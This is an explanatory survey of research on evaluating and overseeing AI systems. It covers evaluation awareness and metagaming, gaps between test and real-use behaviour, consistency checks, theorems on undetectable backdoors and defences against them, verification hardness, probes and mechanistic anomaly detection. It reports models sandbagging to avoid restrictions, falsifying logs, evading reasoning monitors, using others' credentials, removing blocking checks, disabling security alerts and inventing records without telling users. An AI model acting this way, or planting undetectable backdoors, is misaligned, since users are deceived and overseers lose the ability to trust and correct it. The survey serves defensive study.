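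A system's awareness that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes what the system does. Anthropic tested this on an earlier version of the model by weakening the internal patterns associated with tests and monitoring. Misaligned behaviour in the audits rose moderately. The largest increase was in the model's willingness to help with harmful requests, and the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small. Weakening unrelated patterns had less effect. Even with the test-related patterns weakened, the model misbehaved less than two of Anthropic's previous models did unmodified. Awareness apparently made the audit results look somewhat too good, but it does not explain most of the model's good behaviour. The method may have only partly weakened the test-related patterns, in which case the true effect of awareness would be larger.

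Anthropic concedes in the same document that its current methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems. In an update to its Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose, it judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, the newer model was also better at getting past monitors that read its written reasoning. If both trends continue, counting how often models say they are being tested will become a less reliable measure of awareness as awareness becomes more common.

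### How training produces reasoning about tests

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced where such reasoning comes from in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" for any reasoning a model does about how someone rewards, grades or monitors its work, when that information lies outside the task itself. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, it may follow an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation.

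Researchers examined a stage in the training of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, that aimed only to improve its abilities. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Metagaming also increased in a task where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise. As the model thought more about oversight, its rate of misaligned actions in the tests fluctuated but showed no clear overall change.

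Later training, which included work on safety, had mixed effects.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the log results means that the model learned to behave well for good reasons or that it learned to think about the grader without writing this down. They also warn that penalising metagaming in the written reasoning could teach models to hide it.

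### Behaving worse in tests than in use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models all behaved worse in tests than in similar situations in real use. They studied how agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Most people who worry about evaluation awareness expect the opposite, that a system will behave better when it knows somebody is watching.

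According to Infobae, the models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. But telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its behaviour. Its guess about the purpose of the test mattered far more. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings respected them 61.3% of the time. Models that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on respected the warnings only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of the planted instructions.

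This kind of correlation could arise if some test cases are more confusing than others. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also told models what the test was for, sometimes falsely. Telling them the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially and telling them a false one lowered it, so models' beliefs about the purpose do affect their behaviour. Those beliefs may not explain the whole gap between tests and real use, because the researchers could match test cases with real cases only approximately.

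The finding makes test results harder to correct. A system that knows it is being tested can look safer than it is if it guesses the test's purpose correctly, or more dangerous if it guesses wrong. If awareness always improved behaviour, a developer could treat a test score as the best case and allow a safety margin.

OpenAI nevertheless reported in December 2026 that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to rank them. The ranking is more reliable when the scores are far apart. Suppose one model respects warnings 40% of the time in the test and 77% in real use, while another respects them 55% of the time in the test and 65% in real use. The test would rank the second model higher, although the first does better in real use.

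### Three ways of gathering evidence

The December account describes how OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence about alignment. Fixed tests for known faults, such as getting around restrictions or misleading users about obstacles, make it easy to compare models and notice when an old fault returns, but they cover only faults that somebody has thought of. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may also look artificial to the next, which can spot inconsistent data or an obstacle placed too conveniently. Tests built from real conversations can also look artificial when another model has to invent the responses of the agent's tools.

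OpenAI also watches its models during training and in real work, where it can find faults that nobody had thought to test for. One agent disabled security alerts because it thought they were covered by a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that tests before its release had missed. The company paused access to the model until it had built new tests and stronger monitoring. But monitors miss some misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Safeguards that block an action also prevent developers from learning what the model would have done next.

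The third source is AI auditors with large amounts of computing power. They change tasks and surroundings, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. The auditors can find a failure that random testing would need millions of attempts to find, but their results do not show how often it would occur in use. If they find nothing, the 3/n formula does not apply, because their attempts are neither independent nor typical.

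All three approaches also require a person or monitor to recognise a failure when it occurs, which is hard when the failure is a subtly biased forecast rather than something obvious like a stolen password.

### Finding contradictions

Contradictions can expose an error even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed looking for sets of answers that cannot all be right. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure proves, before the tournament starts, that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though not which one.

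Chess was a good place to test evaluators that humans cannot check, because chess programs had long been stronger than any human. A person can see who won a game but often cannot judge a program's evaluation of a single position. However, the rules of chess imply that some positions are equally good. For example, if a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board makes it no better or worse for either player. Researchers applied this check to 200,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In about 180 of them (0.09%), its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. In another position, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but put the chance at 0% once Black had played that move.

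Letting the program search eight times as long reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm designed to find bad cases found up to nine times as many severe contradictions as random sampling.

The team also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now long outdated, on questions about future events. They then tried to make the models more consistent by asking them to consider the opposite question before answering. The table gives the share of serious contradictions for GPT-4.

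| Check | Ordinary instructions | Asked to consider the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite should add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question should not change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The new instructions helped only with the check they addressed. The increases in the other two rows may be due to chance, since the last row covers only 51 sets of questions. But the experiment suggests that a developer who trains a system to pass certain checks should reserve other checks for the acceptance test.

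A system can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. For example, a chess program that rated every position as a draw would satisfy all the rules Fluri and colleagues used, but it would be useless. Similarly, a system that reports what a human evaluator would conclude gives consistent answers wherever the imagined evaluator's beliefs are consistent, even where those beliefs are false. Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency checks might expose dishonest models, because they assumed that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This is plausible for a liar who invents each answer separately, but less plausible for a system that bases all its answers on one coherent but false account of the world.

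Developers can apply the same idea to behaviour. When Hsu and Arnesen changed the stated purpose of a test, some models changed how they responded to a warning. Whether an agent should respect a warning does not depend on the test's purpose, so those models must have been wrong in at least one version. Such comparisons also work on tasks whose results people cannot judge, as long as people can tell which details should not matter. To catch a system that behaves well only in tests, however, developers need at least one version realistic enough that the system mistakes it for ordinary use.

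## Finding rare hidden failures: what the theorems say

A developer can observe a system's behaviour in tests and also has its complete description, including all its weights and the code that uses them. In principle, this description determines the system's answer to any input. Several theorems establish when an evaluator can use the description to find rare failures in a reasonable time.

### A model of rare failure

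In the simplest model, an input is a string of n bits and the system answers 0 or 1, for example to refuse or approve a loan. Let g be a function that answers every input acceptably, and let f be the function that the system actually computes. If inputs x arrive at random from some distribution, f fails rarely when

P(f(x) ≠ g(x)) ≤ ε

for some small ε. A subtly misaligned system has a small ε, but on some of the inputs where f differs from g, its answer may do great harm.

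An evaluator with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the answers. With white-box access it also has the full description of f, but it still cannot try every input. An input of 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible values. Theorists therefore usually ask what an evaluator can do in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30.

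The evaluator could check whether f contains a hidden failure before anyone uses it, or check whether f is failing on each input as it arrives. The second task is easier because the evaluator does not have to find the bad input itself. It is also enough if the developer can withhold f's answer whenever the evaluator flags a failure.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection will reveal. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to judge loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds the model accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets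 it get any application approved by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

Their black-box result applies to any model. Without the key, someone who can only query the original and backdoored versions cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on.

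The white-box result is stronger but narrower. Even with the model's weights, its training data and the random numbers used in training, an inspector cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two fairly simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems about high-dimensional grids, or about finding a pattern planted in random data, are infeasible to solve. Whether the same attack works with other popular training methods is an open question.

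Under these assumptions, an efficient inspector flags backdoored models at almost the same rate as honest ones, so the bank learns almost nothing when a model passes.

The result matters less for ordinary training, where nobody chooses the random numbers to hide something. But if a developer lets a possibly misaligned AI system build or train another one, that system could act as the malicious trainer.

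### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked whether an evaluator can at least recognise a trigger when it arrives. They define success by a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an acceptable function g from a known class.
2. Chance draws a trigger, x*, from that distribution.
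3. The attacker chooses a function f from the same class that differs from g on x*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either g with a random input or f with x*, each with probability 50%, and must accept or reject.

The defender sees the full description of the function but does not know which of the two it has received. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

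The order of the first two steps is essential. Suppose the class contains only functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker saw x* before choosing g, it could choose a g that returns 1 on x* and an f that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or g, the defender would almost always see a function that returns 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated input on which it returns 0, and could only guess. When the attacker has to choose g first, g almost certainly returns 0 on x*, so f must return 1 there to differ from it. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the given input, and will almost never be wrong.

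#### How varied the functions are

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on how varied the functions in the class are. The usual measure of variety is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule in a class approves every loan below some limit and refuses the rest. For any one loan, some rule approves it and another refuses it. But for two loans of different sizes, no rule approves the larger and refuses the smaller, so the VC dimension is 1.

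Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is, for classes with a large VC dimension V,

max(1/2, 1 − c × V × ε)

where c stays between two fixed positive numbers. The defender can therefore win almost every time if failures are much rarer than 1/V. If they are about as common as 1/V or more so, the attacker can take V inputs that the class can label in every way, give them random labels, and change the label of one. The result is another random labelling, and nothing about it reveals which label has changed.

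#### The voting defence

When failures are rare enough, the defender can win by taking a majority vote. It runs the received function on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from these examples alone, and uses the new function to predict the answer for the input in question. It repeats this many times with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the received function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

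The samples must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that most of them contain no inputs on which f and g differ. If they were larger, the new functions could learn the backdoor too. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) examples per vote, so at least four in five samples contain no altered answers. With a few thousand votes, the chance of a wrong verdict is then at most about 15 × V × ε. The table applies this limit to a class with a VC dimension of 100.

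| Share of inputs on which f and g differ | Examples per vote | Highest chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 200,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | No guarantee |

Unlike testing, this defence works better when the failure is rarer. An attacker who changes very few answers has to choose an unusual function, and a function learned from scratch on ordinary examples is unlikely to be unusual in the same way.

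For large models, though, there may be a wide range of failure rates that neither method covers. A class of functions that each take k bits to describe has a VC dimension of at most k. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits to describe, so the class of such models has a VC dimension of at most 16 billion. If the VC dimension is anywhere near that maximum, the voting defence is guaranteed to work only against failures much rarer than one in 16 billion. A few thousand tests can rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000, so neither method would cover the rates in between.

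### When the defender's time is limited

The general voting defence also takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model. A faster version exists for any class that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn to any desired accuracy from random examples. But some classes, such as decision trees, can be defended without learning.

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Suppose inputs are uniformly random and a tree has 1,000 branches. A branch that ends after k questions handles 1/2^k of all inputs, so fewer than one input in a million gets past 30 questions. An attacker who wants to change the answer on only a tiny share of inputs needs a very long branch to single them out. The defender can reject any input that gets past 30 questions. This catches nearly every change that affects fewer than one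 input in 2^61, and it takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it is based on how the function reaches its answer. They also show that a similar defence, looking for a step that receives an unusual combination of values, can fail for formulas built from "and" and "or". An attacker can write a formula that misbehaves on exactly one input while every combination at every step occurs for at least one in eight random inputs. Rewriting the formula in another form exposes the unusual step, but the defender would need to know which form to use.

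Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every function that a computer can evaluate quickly. The proof relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its workings are unreadable but its behaviour stays the same. An attacker can change the program's answer on a single input out of 2^n, called the trigger. No polynomial-time defender will do noticeably better than guessing at detecting the change, even when given the full program and the trigger.

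#### Where a misaligned system differs from the attacker

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a system that cooperates during training and stops when it notices signs that training is over. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation but could easily produce a network that is hard to read in a less formal sense. A record of the whole training process also gives the developer an advantage over the defender in the game. In their proof, a defender could easily find the trigger if they had the secret number the attacker used to build the function.

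But the analogy understates the developer's problem, because the attacker has to accept a random trigger, while a misaligned system's failures would follow from its training and design. The agent that crosses a grid by following guardrails is an example. If the defender trains new agents on its behaviour in layouts with guardrails, they may well learn to follow guardrails too, and would then vote for its wrong moves in layouts without them. The researchers find learning-based defences unsatisfying because a similar learning process produced the fault.

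### Getting help from an AI that nobody trusts

The voting defence is too slow because it involves an enormous search. In another version of the game, a powerful AI system does this search, and the evaluator checks its claims without trusting it.

Nature chooses an acceptable function g from a known class and a uniformly random input x*. The AI then supplies a function f from the same class. Before deployment, the evaluator can read the full description of f, question the AI, and obtain g's answer to any input it submits. After deployment it has no further access to g, and it must either flag each new input or let it through. The class is verifiably acceptable if an evaluator that works in polynomial time can meet two conditions with a probability above 98%:

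- If f is identical to g and the AI has been honest throughout, the evaluator flags at most 1% of inputs.
- If f gives the wrong answer on x*, the evaluator flags x*.

A theorem shows that, for large enough n, every class of functions that have n² bits of parameters and run in polynomial time is verifiably acceptable. This holds even for functions that an attacker can obfuscate, because the evaluator now has help with the search. f also need not be close to g, because the evaluator can learn about g directly.

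#### The strategy

The evaluator first obtains g's answers on n³ random inputs. Let B be the set of all functions in the class that match all these answers. B may be too large for the evaluator to list, so the AI states B's size and proves that it is correct. When a new input x arrives, the AI must prove that more than 99% of the functions in B give the same answer as f on x. If the AI cannot, or if it breaks the rules of the proof, the evaluator flags x.

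Suppose 99.9% of the functions in B output 0 on some input. If f also outputs 0, an honest AI can prove the agreement, and the evaluator doesn't flag the input. If f outputs 1, only 0.1% of B agrees with it, and the evaluator flags the input. If B is split 60 to 40, the evaluator flags the input whatever f outputs, even though f may be right.

#### Why each lemma is needed

The first lemma keeps the AI from lying about the size of B. The evaluator cannot count B, so the AI could otherwise make 1,000 agreeing functions look like 99% of B by claiming that B has only 1,005 members. The lemma relies on interactive proofs, in which a checker asks unpredictable questions that would almost certainly expose a false claim. A related procedure lets the AI prove that a set is at least roughly a certain size, and the evaluator uses it to check how many functions agree with f. An approximate count is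 enough because the evaluator only needs to tell more than 99% from less than 1%.

A correct count would be worthless if B were full of functions that matched g on the sample and differed from it widely elsewhere. The second lemma rules this out. A function that differs from g on at least 1/n of all inputs matches g on n³ random inputs with a probability of at most

(1 − 1/n)^(n³) ≈ e^(−n²)

The class contains at most 2^(n²) functions, so the probability that any such function gets into B is at most about (2/e)^(n²). This is already about 5 × 10^−14 for n = 10.

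The third lemma limits false alarms. Every function in B is now wrong on fewer than 1/n of inputs, but their errors could fall in different places, so that for almost every input, at least one function in B is wrong. But only the share of B that is wrong on a given input matters. Averaged over all inputs, this share is below 1/n, so it exceeds 1% on fewer than 100/n of them. For large n, then, on at least 99% of inputs, at least 99% of B agrees with g. If f is identical to g, an honest AI can prove this agreement on those inputs.

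The fourth lemma ensures that the evaluator catches the bad input. Since x* is random, at least 99% of B very likely agrees with g on x* too. There are only two possible answers, so if f differs from g on x*, at most 1% of B agrees with f. The AI then cannot prove that more than 99% of B agrees with f, so the evaluator flags x*.

#### What the theorem requires

The proof requires the bad input to be random, so it fails if the AI can choose that input. For n = 10,000, the lemmas still allow nearly all of B to be wrong on up to about one input in 10,000. An AI that could choose where to fail would pick one of those inputs, supply a function that gives the same wrong answer as B, and correctly prove that almost all of B agrees with it. On hard-to-supervise tasks, these may be the inputs where the examples that people can check suggest the wrong conclusion.

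The theorem also assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power. The AI has to count the members of a set by going through as many as 2^(n²) functions, a number with more than 3,000 digits when n = 100. No real system could do this, and nobody has yet replaced the assumption with a feasible one.

The evaluator also has to consult the AI about every input after deployment. If the AI refused to cooperate, the evaluator would flag everything, leaving the developer with a safe but useless system. Extending the theorem to several bad inputs might be fairly easy, but removing the need to consult the AI during deployment looks harder.

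Getting enough correct answers may be the most serious practical problem. With the proof's figures, 100/n must be at most 1%, so n must be at least 10,000 and the evaluator needs a trillion answers from g. A tighter proof might lower that number, but on tasks that people cannot judge, the evaluator has no source of correct answers. The theorem only shows how to extend trusted answers from a sample to other inputs of the same kind.

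### Proving that a system has no bad inputs

A developer who proved beforehand that f never fails would not need to check inputs one by one. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that no general procedure can produce such a proof for complex systems in open-ended use, and cites several results on how hard these proofs are to find.

The oldest of the results about neural networks comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which proved that verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs is NP-complete. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Each unit is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations to consider. Anyone can quickly check whether a given input violates the property, but no known method finds such inputs quickly in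 every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved a much stronger result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Under standard assumptions, any general method for deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one text, or whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The second problem is a version of deciding whether f equals g.

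The difficulty comes from how much a small transformer can express. The length of the shortest text it accepts can grow roughly like 2^(2^N), where N reflects the transformer's size. For N = 10, this is about 10^308 symbols. No real system will ever receive such an input, and a developer can limit input length. A limit removes this source of difficulty, but the number of possible inputs is still exponential in their length.

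Their proof also uses a simplified transformer in which each attention unit looks at only one position in the text, while those in real transformers spread their attention over many. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) describes this simplification as a stepping stone towards understanding real transformers, and notes that real transformers often focus on very few positions. The gap may therefore be modest, but it is another reason not to treat the result as a measure of how hard today's models are to verify.

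*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies such results to alignment directly. It argues that, for simple networks, deciding whether a system has any non-trivial alignment property over all possible inputs is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

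Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and calls alignment through machine learning a logical contradiction. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list every rule for good behaviour, but that teaching a system to be safe would require examples covering all of those rules. This argument would also rule out learning that the theorem about the untrusted AI shows is possible. In that theorem, n³ examples are enough to exclude every function that is wrong on more than 1/n of the 2^n possible inputs, and nobody has to list the correct answers to the rest. Yao's separate claim about verification is more plausible. It assumes that systems are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers on a large set of inputs, and that a system counts as safe only if no input leads to catastrophe.

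### From the worst case to trained systems

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a trained network may not be one of them. In the same paper, Katz and colleagues applied their method to 45 prototype networks for warning unmanned aircraft about collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. The method succeeded because it could ignore many of the units and rarely had to check both states of a unit. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying a type of network common in image recognition, likewise notes that checking both states is often unnecessary.

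Großmann accepts that the hardness results do not make every system or property hard to verify. He replies that a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones, and that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims a method works for every system. But a developer needs a guarantee only for the system it plans to use, and it can influence what that system is.

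A verifier can be useful without settling every case. Suppose it reports "proved" only when it has a proof, and "don't know" otherwise. The hardness results imply that an efficient verifier of this kind will sometimes falsely reject a good system by reporting "don't know", but they don't imply that it will ever pass a bad one. A developer could therefore train many systems and keep one that passes. Doing this with a learned evaluator would be risky, because selecting systems that pass also selects those the evaluator wrongly approves. If the verifier's proof is correct, a system that passes can be bad only in ways the proved property doesn't cover.

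Those gaps are a bigger obstacle for alignment than the worst-case theorems. The aircraft rule involves a few numbers, such as distance and speed, and engineers could specify it exactly, but nobody can yet specify honesty, or sound judgement about a twenty-year forecast, in a form that a verifier could use. The networks in the experiment were also tiny by current standards. The success with aircraft shows that worst-case hardness does not always prevent verification, but it is weak evidence that anyone could verify the alignment of a large language model.

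The cryptographic results are harder to set aside than the worst-case ones, because an undetectable backdoor is hard to find in the typical model that the malicious trainer produces, not just in a few unusual ones. The best defence against these backdoors is to control how the system is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers supplied by the customer or generated jointly by several parties. This would block their white-box backdoors, but the proof would require considerably more computation than the training itself. It would also not help against a fault that honest training produces.

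They considered two remedies that need no access to the training process. The customer could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but they showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. The customer could also add random noise to each input, which can neutralise a trigger that depends on very small changes to the input. But the customer must know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design the trigger to withstand it.

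Developers could also choose designs that are easier to check. Decision trees allow a fast defence that obfuscated programs do not, and limiting input length rules out the astronomically long triggers that make transformers hard to analyse in theory. Yao lists restricting a system's expressive power as one of the few options, along with accepting some risk or finding new methods. Such restrictions would probably make systems less capable, since nobody has built a decision tree that can do research mathematics. For developers who want to keep using large neural networks, the mechanistic defence is the most promising lead in these theorems, because it depends on how a network reaches its answer and does not require a proof about every possible input.

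## Judging a system by its internals

Two systems can behave identically in every test and still reach their answers in different ways. In Santos-Grueiro's grid, for example, the agent that avoids lava and the agent that follows guardrails have the same test record. An inspector who could trace how the second agent chooses its path might find that it depends on the guardrails and ignores the lava. The inspector would know that this agent is unsafe without guardrails, even if nobody had built a layout without them.

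Developers could use white-box evidence to answer several questions, and a method that works for one may not help with another. In the vault that Christiano and colleagues imagined, a developer might want to find out whether the predictor believes the diamond is still there. Another question is whether the video shows a diamond for the usual reason, which a developer may be able to answer without identifying any of the predictor's beliefs. A third is how often the system would let a thief steal the diamond, which the developer might want to calculate across situations that nobody has tested.

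### Reading a belief

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. To train a probe, developers run the model on statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations h at one layer. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the formula

P(statement is true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

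matches the labels as well as possible. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If a layer had only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = 0, the sum would be 2.5 and the probe would give the statement a 92% probability of being true. The model itself does not change.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues tested whether probes still work when a model's answers are false. Using 12 sets of questions, they trained probes in contexts where the models answered truthfully. They then tested the probes in contexts that mentioned "Bob", where they had trained the models to make systematic errors. Some test questions were harder than any used to train the probes.

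Their measure is the AUROC, which Gorbett and Jana also used for warnings from a second model. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between the models' scores in truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on the harder questions. For example, if a model's answers scored 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.45 in Bob's, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.90, and one that recovered 75% would score about 0.83.

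The models' internals therefore contained much of the right answer even when their output was wrong. The probes worked especially well in the middle layers, which suggests that the training may have left the models' knowledge largely intact and mainly changed the later steps. A system that had learned to give convenient answers throughout its training might not represent the truth in a form that probes can read as easily. Probes also face the human simulator problem, because a probe might pick up a capable model's representation of what a human evaluator would conclude.

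### Describing activations in words

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. Newer tools are meant to describe activations more freely. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites two of them, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. Its own method instead trains a second personality inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal states. This method draws on earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. But an evaluator that shares most of its machinery with the system it evaluates may also share its faults. A separate decoder has a different weakness, though, because developers can check its descriptions only where they already know what the activations represent.

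Tools of this kind can recover information that a model's training discourages it from stating. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither its training data nor its instructions. One method took activations from earlier layers and applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word predictions. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, many of which people can recognise. These methods recovered the word, but black-box methods did too, so the experiment does not show that access to internals was necessary.

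The team also knew that there was a secret to find. Developers and auditors who examine an ordinary model don't know whether there is one, so they need to know how often a tool reports a secret that isn't there. As a rough guide, Anthropic's tool for translating activations into words raised apparent false alarms in about 0.3% of turns of ordinary programming work.

A false-alarm rate of 0.3% is high for finding something rare. If a harmful intention occurs in one turn out of 10,000, a tool with this rate would raise about 3,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones in a million turns. The tool would still help reviewers who can recognise the intention once they look, because they would read about 3,100 turns instead of a million. It would help much less on hard-to-supervise tasks, where reviewers may be unable to tell the correct alarms from the false ones.

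### Recognising an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, has looked for a way to avoid translating beliefs altogether. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to the vault in four steps:

1. Collect cases in which the video shows the diamond in place and the diamond really is there.
2. Explain why the predictor's computation produces such videos. One explanation might be that it represents cameras receiving light from a stable arrangement of atoms.
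3. When a new plan also leads to a reassuring video, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it does not, flag the plan.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The video does not change, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation for the video no longer holds, so the detector flags the plan even if no human had thought of fakes.

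For example, suppose a system's output is the sum of two internal quantities, a and b. In the trusted cases, a averages 5 and b is always 0, so all the variation in the output comes from a. One new input produces an output of 8 because a is 8 and b is 0, and another produces 8 because a is 5 and b is 3. An evaluator who sees only the outputs cannot tell these inputs apart. The detector would accept the first, because the usual source of variation explains the whole difference from the average, and would flag the second, because the difference comes from b.

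Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, but a model may process a strange input in the usual way or an ordinary-looking one in an unusual way. ARC hopes that looking for unusual processing will expose a system that behaves well during training only to survive it. In training, the system's answers would vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it later gives a false answer for strategic reasons, the answer would differ because that decision has changed. A developer who catches this could shut the system down and retrain it, if that one answer has not already done too much harm.

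The plan depends on what counts as the same reason. Under a narrow standard, the detector will reject harmless new behaviour, such as a system protecting the diamond from a flood for the first time, because the diamond would be safe for a new reason. Under a broad standard, it may accept a betrayal, because a system that always does whatever best serves its long-term aims could be said to have the same reason for honesty in training and for betrayal afterwards. Nobody has yet shown that a standard between the two would reject the betrayal and accept the flood defence.

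ARC suggests practising on simpler distinctions in language models. A character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or because the model treats the character as not knowing the answer. A detector given many examples of the first kind should be able to flag the second. Researchers can check its results by writing stories in which they know which reason applies.

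### An experiment with anomaly detectors

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a simplified version of the idea on models like those of Mallen's team. The original models always answered correctly for "Alice" and used a faulty rule for "Bob", so a detector trained on Alice's questions could succeed just by detecting an unfamiliar name. To prevent this, Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each kind of behaviour. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones.

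A typical detector calculated the mean and variation of the activations on trusted questions. It then scored each new question by how far its activations lay from that mean, relative to their usual variation. With a single activation, this distance would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. Other detectors estimated how the model's answer would change if parts of its computation changed.

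The additional names made detection harder or no easier on every task but one. The table shows AUROC scores for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks where both models had learned the faulty behaviour.

| Task | Mistral, average over detectors | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average over detectors | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
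| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detectors worked well on arithmetic but often did no better than guessing elsewhere. The "best detector" columns also overstate performance, because the researchers had to know which answers were faulty to pick the best detector. The population questions were an unusually hard test, since the right answer was nearly always "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones.

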